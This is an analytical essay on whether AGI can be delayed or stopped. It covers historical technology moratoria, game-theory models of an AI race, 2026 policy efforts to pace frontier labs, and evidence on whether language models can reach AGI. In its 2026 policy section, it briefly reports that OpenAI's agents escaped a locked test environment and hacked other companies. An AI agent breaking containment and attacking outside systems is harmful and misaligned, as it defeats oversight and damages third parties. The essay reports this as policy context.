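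The five countries on Rhodes's list were all at war or preparing for it, so they don't show what peaceful governments would have done. But a peaceful world would probably still have built nuclear reactors for electricity, and reactors produce plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Building a bomb would have become cheaper each decade, much as Bostrom expects of neglected technologies, and only one frightened government would have had to start. Zelikow's doubt about the bomb's timing is therefore much easier to accept than his doubt that it would have been built at all.

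### When restraint holds

| What people gave up | For how long | Benefit forgone | How easy a violation is to see | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Seven months, then regulation | A short delay | Hard from outside the laboratory | None during the pause, two under the later rules |
| Cloning people | 30 years so far | Small | Hard without a DNA test | None confirmed |
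| Editing heritable genes | Since the 1980s in the US | Moderate, and growing | Hard without a DNA test | He Jiankui |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Decades in Italy | Up to tens of billions of dollars a year | Very easy | None known |
| Biological weapons | Since 1975 | Uncertain, and smaller for nuclear powers | Very hard | The Soviet Union |
| Nuclear weapons, in most countries | Since about 1970 | Large for a country with dangerous enemies | Fairly easy, since the plants are large | North Korea, Iraq and Libya |

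None of these cases is an example of the whole world going without a technology for decades when a violator could have gained a lot from it in secret. Cloning would be easy to hide, but few people want it. Nuclear power is valuable, but nobody can secretly run a power station, and many countries never gave it up. Biological weapons come closest, but the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban for most of two decades. Whether AGI would be as hard to hide as a reactor or as easy to hide as a germ laboratory depends on how companies build it.

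### Postponing and renouncing

A defender of inevitability can reply that most of these refusals are only delays. Cook-Deegan points out that "moratorium" originally meant permission for a debtor to pay later. The 1974 pause was a moratorium in this sense, because it was due to end once scientists had assessed the risks. In other cases, Cook-Deegan writes, the word means "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

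The wording of a rule often indicates whether its drafters meant it to be temporary or permanent. For years the US committee that reviewed gene therapy said it would not "at present" consider proposals for heritable changes, which left room to consider them later. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop such weapons. But the wording is a poor guide to how long a rule will last. The Soviet Union broke its permanent promise almost immediately, while the US Congress kept renewing supposedly temporary limits on federal funding for embryo research. When Cook-Deegan wrote, some version of those limits had been in force for most of 23 years, although much of the research had moved to private clinics.

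Britain has already made an exception to its rules against heritable changes. Cook-Deegan described a proposal to prevent certain inherited diseases by replacing a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's. Mitochondria are small structures in the cell that carry their own genes, and daughters would pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children. Britain legalized a technique of this kind in 2015, and ten years later doctors there reported eight births.

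It is reasonable to suspect that some clinic will one day offer gene editing for embryos, and perhaps cloning. But any refusal might prove temporary, because no generation can bind the next one. If we count every unbuilt technology as merely postponed, we could never say that anyone had given up a technology.

Hazard rates make the limits of this evidence clearer. Suppose that once a technology is possible and useful, the chance that someone builds it is at least 50 percent each year. If cloning a person had been possible and useful since Dolly, the chance of thirty years without a clone would be at most 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. Even if cloning became feasible only in 2013, the chance would be at most about one in 8,000. Anyone who thinks people build possible and useful technologies this quickly has to say that human cloning still isn't possible or isn't useful enough.

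If the yearly chance is 2 percent, the probability of thirty years without a clone is 0.98³⁰, or 55 percent. Yet the chance of a clone within the following century is 87 percent, and over a thousand years it is practically certain. Thirty years without a clone therefore refute the claim that it always happens at once, but they are also what one would expect if cloning were bound to happen eventually.

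As a record of restraint gets longer, the highest plausible yearly chance of a violation falls only slowly. If that chance is a constant p, the probability of n years without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p is hard to believe if it puts this probability below 5 percent, but p can still be as high as roughly 3/n. After thirty years of restraint, the yearly chance could still be nearly 10 percent, and after fifty years, almost 6 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years.

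As with AGI, a refusal has a real chance of lasting forever only if the yearly chance of a violation keeps falling fast enough. It could fall if the norm grew stronger with age. Cook-Deegan cites the rules that protect people in medical experiments as a norm that took hold, since two generations of researchers had come to take them for granted. With gene editing, the chance of a violation may instead be rising as the methods become safer and more laboratories learn them.

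Lovely accepts that if humans survive for many millennia, nobody can rule out that they will eventually build AGI. But Lovely rejects the belief that AGI is imminent and resistance is futile, and argues that it matters a great deal whether AGI arrives in five, 20 or 100 years. The historical cases are much better evidence that societies can delay AGI than that they can refuse it forever. They also count against the general claim that nobody can stop a useful technology, because people have stopped some for decades, at least in places where they had the power to.

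## Could the development of AGI be stopped today?

Whether anyone could stop the development of AGI depends on who is able to build it, how badly they want to, and whether others could detect their attempts. These became practical questions in 2026, when some of the people building the most advanced AI asked governments to help slow its development.

### The prize and the rivals

The argument that nobody can stop AGI starts with its economic value. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that the AI company Anthropic boasts of a possible market of $30 trillion. That is roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. Investors have already bet on AI, and about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on the belief that it will succeed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A government that stopped the work could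 therefore wipe out a good part of its voters' savings.

Rivalry also makes it harder to stop. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, and AGI may arrive anyway. Countries face the same problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), supports slowing the industry down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official who distrusts the United States could make the same argument against letting the United States build AI first.

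The economist David Friedman made a more general argument in an essay for Cato Unbound. He wrote that only one country has to accept a useful technology, and the world has many countries with different politics, religions and prejudices. He also expected little resistance, because people object to sudden jumps more than to gradual change, and a chain of small improvements could lead from an ordinary computer to a machine as intelligent as a person. The events of 2026 count somewhat against this second point, since AI improved gradually and many of the people improving it still became alarmed.

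The first point is largely arithmetic. If 190 countries could build AGI and each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 85 percent. With only two such countries, it would be about 2 percent. Friedman's argument is therefore strong only if many countries can build the technology. It also supports only premise 4, that nothing will permanently stop the work. Friedman thought the program needed for human-level AI might come next week, next century or never.

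### A race with two players

Axios describes the race toward AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose A and B, two companies or countries, each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers are invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
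| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had held back.

These scores assume that winning is good for the winner. Suppose instead that an AGI built by either player might cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A's average scores then depend on how likely the disaster is:

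| | No chance of disaster | 50% chance | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B races | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If disaster is certain, A gains nothing by racing. When the chance of disaster is 50 percent, A should hold back if B does, because 3 is better than 2, but should race if B races, because 1 is better than 0.5. The dilemma has become a problem of trust, since each player does best by doing what the other does. With these scores, this change happens once the chance of disaster passes 25 percent.

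So fear alone may not end a race that has already begun, but it could if both sides racing is more dangerous than one side racing alone, for instance because each skips safety tests to stay ahead. If the chance of disaster is 30 percent when one side races and 70 percent when both do, A's expected payoff is 0.7 if it lets B race alone and 0.6 if it joins in. A should then hold back regardless of what B does.

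Both sides also have to see the danger. If B thinks the chance of disaster is only 5 percent, B will race regardless. If A thinks the chance is 50 percent but knows B's opinion, A's best choice is to race as well.

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti answers the argument about China by saying that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither wants to destroy itself. This would be a good answer if everyone saw the danger, but Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and others are more optimistic than he is. Someone who expects AGI mainly to cure diseases and end poverty may think it better for both sides to race than for both to hold back, in which case there is no dilemma.

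Rival companies, unlike rival countries, are subject to a government that can punish whichever one races. Suppose racing carried a penalty of 2 points in the first table. When B holds back, A would get 2 by racing and 3 by holding back. When B races, A would get 0 by racing and 1 by holding back. A would therefore hold back in both cases. This helps explain why companies that won't stop on their own may sincerely ask for a law that stops them all.

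### How few could do it

The best reason to think people could stop AGI is that so few can build it. Borretti contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted and even North Korea managed to build. Only the United States and China are in the AI race. The researchers who can advance the state of the art are so few that they keep moving between the same companies, which have adopted the same methods at about the same time.

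Borretti counts two frontier companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also includes Google DeepMind among the top laboratories, but a third company would hardly change the argument. Borretti's claim that these companies have little political power to resist regulation is more doubtful, because so much of the stock market depends on them.

The companies also rely on chips that very few firms can make. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments could cut off the supply. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the US Senate that chips and the tools for making them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Chhabra wanted to keep the United States ahead,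 but governments could use the same controls to slow all developers.

This concentration may not last. The hundreds of billions of dollars Borretti mentions are the cost of advancing the frontier, and repeating what the leaders have already done costs far less. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, a model competitive with leading American ones. That figure excluded earlier research, salaries and the purchase of the chips, but it was still surprisingly low.

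AGI is a fixed level of ability, so the price of reaching it should fall over time. If reaching it cost $100 billion today and the price halved every year, it would cost about $100 million in ten years and $100,000 in twenty. Nobody knows whether costs would fall that fast for that long. But while enforcing a ban today would only require watching a few giant companies, it might one day require watching thousands of small ones.

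Open-weight models make enforcement even harder, because their developers publish the trained network for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones, and the best are now only months behind the frontier. In November the programmer Willison (2026) was running a 27-billion-parameter version of one of them, Qwen 3.8, on a laptop.

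But having a copy of a model doesn't give anyone the means to build a much better one. The followers also owe some of their speed to the leaders, because some train their models on the answers of more capable ones, a practice called distillation. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while saying that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

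Smugglers have also weakened the existing controls on chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they took about 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips. The estimated 140,000 chips would be enough for a large data center if one buyer had them all, but Nvidia sells millions of chips a year. Smuggling is also a bigger problem for a blockade of one country than for a worldwide halt, in which nobody would be making chips to smuggle.

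For now, a few governments acting together could probably stop frontier AI development, though it would be harder for them in ten years.

### What people tried in 2026

The US government showed in June how quickly it can restrict access to AI models. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees. The company shut off access for everyone that night. In a notice reproduced by Willison, Anthropic announced on June 30 that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

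For less than three weeks, one government department kept two of the world's most capable models out of use without needing a new law. This is good evidence that governments have some power over AI companies. It is weaker evidence that they could stop AGI, because the department's order restricted who could use two finished models and didn't forbid Anthropic from training better ones.

In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reports. A week after the disclosure, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the letter in full. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's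 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one count, the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3 percent of OpenAI's.

The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to set a pace for everyone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thought the effort could begin with just the United States and China. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, found the letter too mild. He doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentioned would help once machines could improve themselves.

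On September 12, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported its direction, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. On September 29, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

Amodei's second essay, of November 30, outlined a law for frontier AI companies. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei argued only a law could make every company comply. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

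Anthropic has started to follow some of these rules by itself. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is about what we would expect from the prisoner's dilemma, since a company can accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too.

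David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large laboratories could easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models could not. This is a fair objection to applying the rules to everyone, but it is less convincing against a law that covers only the few companies at the frontier. It would apply again if small models became dangerous enough to need the same rules. Karpf questions Amodei's motives for a different reason, which is that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei began calling for it to slow down. Karpf also doesn't think AI companies should set the pace.

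Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to win support for an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). A country could meet all of these conditions and still build AGI, provided that people could control it. Controlling it may be difficult, because Britain's AI Security Institute has found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

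Even this modest plan faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". American policy could change, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026). But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found that the campaign had produced no new laws or real enforcement.

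### Slower, paused or never

None of these proposals would prevent AGI forever, and most would only slow it down. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to develop and the law adds a three-month wait. If AGI is five generations away, it would arrive in 45 months instead of 30. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. A fifteen-month delay could still matter a great deal if it gave people time to make AGI safe.

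A temporary halt goes further. The "Statement on Superintelligence", published in October 2025, called for a ban on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 29,000 people had signed by the time the conservative group TPUSA reported on it. If scientists never agreed, the ban would become permanent. But if both conditions were met, the statement would allow superintelligence to be built, and the ban might allow AGI in the meantime.

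A ban would have to be permanent to keep AGI from ever being built, which is much harder than closing a few data centers. It would have to outlast every government that agreed to it and cover countries that can't build AGI today. It would also have to hold if war, or fear of war, made AGI more tempting. Even a tiny yearly chance that someone broke the ban would add up over the centuries unless that chance kept shrinking.

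Enforcing a ban on AGI would keep getting harder, because the general advances that Bostrom expects to make neglected technologies easy to develop could do the same for a banned one. Borretti finds it reassuring that a lone genius can't run a superintelligence on a laptop today, but preventing AGI permanently would require making sure that no one ever can. The brain's low power use suggests that an AGI may not always need a building full of chips that inspectors can find. Enforcers might eventually have to restrict ordinary computers or research that makes AI more efficient.

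*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) discusses a similar problem with "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen thinks that if nobody could defend against such a recipe, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. AGI is not a recipe for ruin today, since a small group can't afford to build it. But anyone who wants to prevent AGI forever has to plan for a time when a small group can. Suppressing whole branches of science would also lose any good they might have produced.

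It is hard to see how separate countries could keep this up indefinitely, because no government above them could punish one that raced to develop AGI. Bostrom calls an authority that could do so a "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, though the last could exist only after AGI had been developed.

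A singleton would solve the prisoner's dilemma because it would have no rivals. But it would have to keep supporting the ban, and any agency powerful enough to enforce a permanent ban on AGI could also enforce much worse things. A singleton is also not strictly necessary, since a treaty among the few countries that control the chip supply might last as long as they do, or a strong taboo might keep people from wanting AGI at all. These possibilities mean that nobody has shown permanent prevention to be impossible, but they are weak grounds for expecting it.

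### Does believing in AGI bring it about?

Vinge claimed that people would stop at nothing to be first. This leads Fisher and Severini to propose adding a "competition explosion" to the two mechanisms Chalmers discussed: machines that design better machines and machines that keep getting faster. They think this competition is why believing AGI is inevitable helps make it so. They hope that greater doubt would leave governments and companies more room to decide what happens.

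Anthropic's history fits this account fairly well. Amodei writes that when many groups can build powerful AI, how they build it matters a great deal, and that the founders believed a careful company could reduce the overall risk. A company has more influence on the others if it is ahead of them, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Someone who thought AGI might never be built would have had much less reason to found such a company.

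The incentives to improve AI would exist even if nobody believed in AGI. Companies would still want to sell better programming assistants than their rivals, and armies would still want better weapons, whether or not anyone called them inevitable. If every executive stopped believing in AGI, they would probably spend less on distant goals, but they would still have good reason to keep improving their models.

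Which side is right depends on the game. In the original prisoner's dilemma, A should race whatever B does, so A's beliefs about B make no difference, but they do matter when the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If A thinks that B will race with probability q, A's expected score is 3(1 − q) + 0.5q from holding back and 2(1 − q) + q from racing, so holding back is better as long as q is below two-thirds. If both governments put q at 50 percent, both should hold back. If each becomes 90 percent sure that the other will race, both should race, even though nothing else has changed.

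Fisher and Severini's argument is therefore strongest where people fear AGI but don't trust each other to hold back, which is roughly the position of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier". It is weaker for companies that see little danger and a large profit. The belief that AGI is inevitable may do the most harm before any agreement exists, since officials who hold it have little reason to spend years negotiating a treaty to stop AGI.

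## Can large language models become AGI?

Nearly all the companies that a slowdown would affect are trying to build AGI from large language models. If these models lead to AGI, people may have little time to decide whether they want it. If they don't, premise 2 of the argument from progress, that people can reach AGI by continuing to improve their machines, is true only if someone finds another method.

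### How developers build a current system

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers run trillions of words of text, split into short pieces called tokens, through the network, which assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a text reads "The ship sank because its hull had a" and continues with "hole". If the network gave "hole" the probability p, its error, or loss, on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 if p was 50 percent and 4.6 if p was 1 percent. After each batch of text, software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The network acquires grammar, facts and some sense of why ships sink because they all help to lower the loss.

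After pretraining, a network only continues documents. It may respond to a question with more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers therefore train it further on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and its use has grown a lot since 2024. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are right. In the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025, a right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the group's average is then subtracted from each score. The average here is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The model doesn't need to be shown how to solve the problem. With this training,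 an early version of R1 went from solving 16 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition to solving 71 percent.

The same training makes models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing more text gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built its reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on top of an ordinary language model, GPT-4o. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra probably succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. With reasoning and tools, recent models can do tasks that take a person about a week of work, though these come from a different set of tasks.

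Finally, developers connect the model to tools. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model that repeats this loop, sometimes for hours, and several agents can divide a job. In October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran, on average, at least four agents at once at their daily peak, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

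Calling an LLM in 2026 a text predictor is therefore only half true. It still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities reflect both what a person would have written next and what has led to right answers, including methods that no person ever wrote down.

### What scaling laws predict

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters in much the same design. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

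L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will write next.

Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 6.9 equally likely tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens takes a hundred times as much computing. The loss then falls to 1.81, or 6.1 tokens, which removes about half of the loss above the formula's floor of 1.69, or 5.4 tokens.

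Formulas like this let a company estimate a model's loss before paying to train it, but they don't predict what the model will be able to do. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models were better than people at guessing the next token, and those models were far from AGI. So a model can beat people at this task and still fail at most jobs. For the same reason, the formula's floor on loss isn't evidence that LLMs will level off below human ability.

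Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that good enough prediction requires understanding. A network would have to solve the crime to predict the name that follows "the murderer is" at the end of a detective novel. This is plausible, but such tokens are so rare that predicting them correctly barely lowers the average loss. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting exactly those tokens right. In late 2025, Sutskever concluded that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, in which progress would depend on new ideas.

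### From minutes to a week

METR's measurements are closer to what people want to know about AGI. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve,

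P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at one-hour tasks 91 percent of the time.

The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take an expert about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At this rate, the horizon grows tenfold each year and would go from a working week to a working year in about 20 months.

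The forum post *METR Time Horizons* found the same tenfold rate early in the year and predicted that the rate would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November, but the prediction also covers 2027.

The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount also doesn't always represent the same progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally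 hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made progress look faster than it was while models were crossing that range, but they passed it some time ago.

An AI with a horizon of a week may still be unable to do a week of somebody's job. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks in its standard suite are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are based on capable people new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who knows the project well would often be faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they do much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program runs tests on it.

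### Proofs that no one had written

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day. A proof-checker can't confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof a day later.

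Alpöge steered the search, moving from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No readable version of the proof exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

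Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern, with one product for each way of picking a single number from every row and column. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a 100 × 100 grid in about a million steps. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent has no such shortcut. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

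These results refute the claim that LLMs can only retrieve what people have already written, since nobody had written these proofs. The models may have recombined known ideas, but human mathematicians also do that. The results are much weaker evidence about work that has no proof-checker. In Lean, a model can fail ten thousand times and waste only computing time, because the checker rejects every failure. Without such a check, mistakes can get through even in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published a large set of AI results on October 6 and had to withdraw three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

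### Work that a computer can't check

AI research includes both checkable and open-ended work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. Between March and October, the agents' estimated completion rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

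Those rates are far below what METR's horizons suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two at 80 percent reliability. Benchmark trends imply that the best models could handle tasks of 26.7 hours by September, while OpenAI's internal data imply about 12 minutes, 133 times less. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Part of the gap probably comes from tasks that a person would also have failed, because research often involves trying things that don't work. But a factor of 133 is hard to explain this way, and OpenAI's success rates are better evidence about real research than a benchmark is.

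METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The results did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which he published the same month with Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

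Developers' training methods give a good reason to expect this gap. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can score a proof in seconds, whereas the choice of a research direction may take years to judge. Whether large language models can become AGI depends on how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and they clearly do to some extent. When OpenAI asked its researchers about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that the company's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgment, though one researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

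### The doubters' survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey with 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey question was about scaling up current approaches, so a respondent who expected AGI from LLMs plus one or two new ideas should also have answered "unlikely". The figure therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of AI researchers thought LLMs could never become AGI, though people often quote it that way. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and agents, whose potential was only starting to become clear when the survey took place. It is debatable whether these count as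 scaling or as new ideas. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers didn't think bigger models would be enough, but it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### Words and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which are learned internal models of how an environment changes. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that LLMs were basically a dead end for reaching superintelligence.

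LeCun's main argument is that a machine trained on text won't learn basic facts about the physical world, such as that unsupported objects fall and that hidden objects still exist, because hardly anyone writes them down. A child learns them from what it sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly two megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is as much data as the text used to train a large LLM, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

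In 2022, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. His claim was testable, and within about a year an OpenAI model answered a question about this correctly. Plenty of text evidently implies the fact, even if none states it. Current models also train on images and video.

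LeCun's argument about robots has held up better. LLMs have done far less for household chores than for mathematics, as he would expect. This matters less for AGI than for a general-purpose robot, because AGI only has to perform cognitive tasks. But some cognitive tasks, such as planning how to get a piano up a narrow staircase, depend on the kind of understanding he has in mind.

### Learning on the job

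Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that LLMs learn from the wrong source. He said they learn what a person would say, while animals learn what happens when they act. An animal has goals and can observe whether it has reached them. In his view, an LLM has no such goal and no way to find out whether it was right. He predicts that systems that learn from their own experience will eventually overtake LLMs.

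Supporters of LLMs often cite Sutton's own 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more computing power have always beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. Sutton replies that LLMs are themselves full of human knowledge, so more general methods may beat them too.

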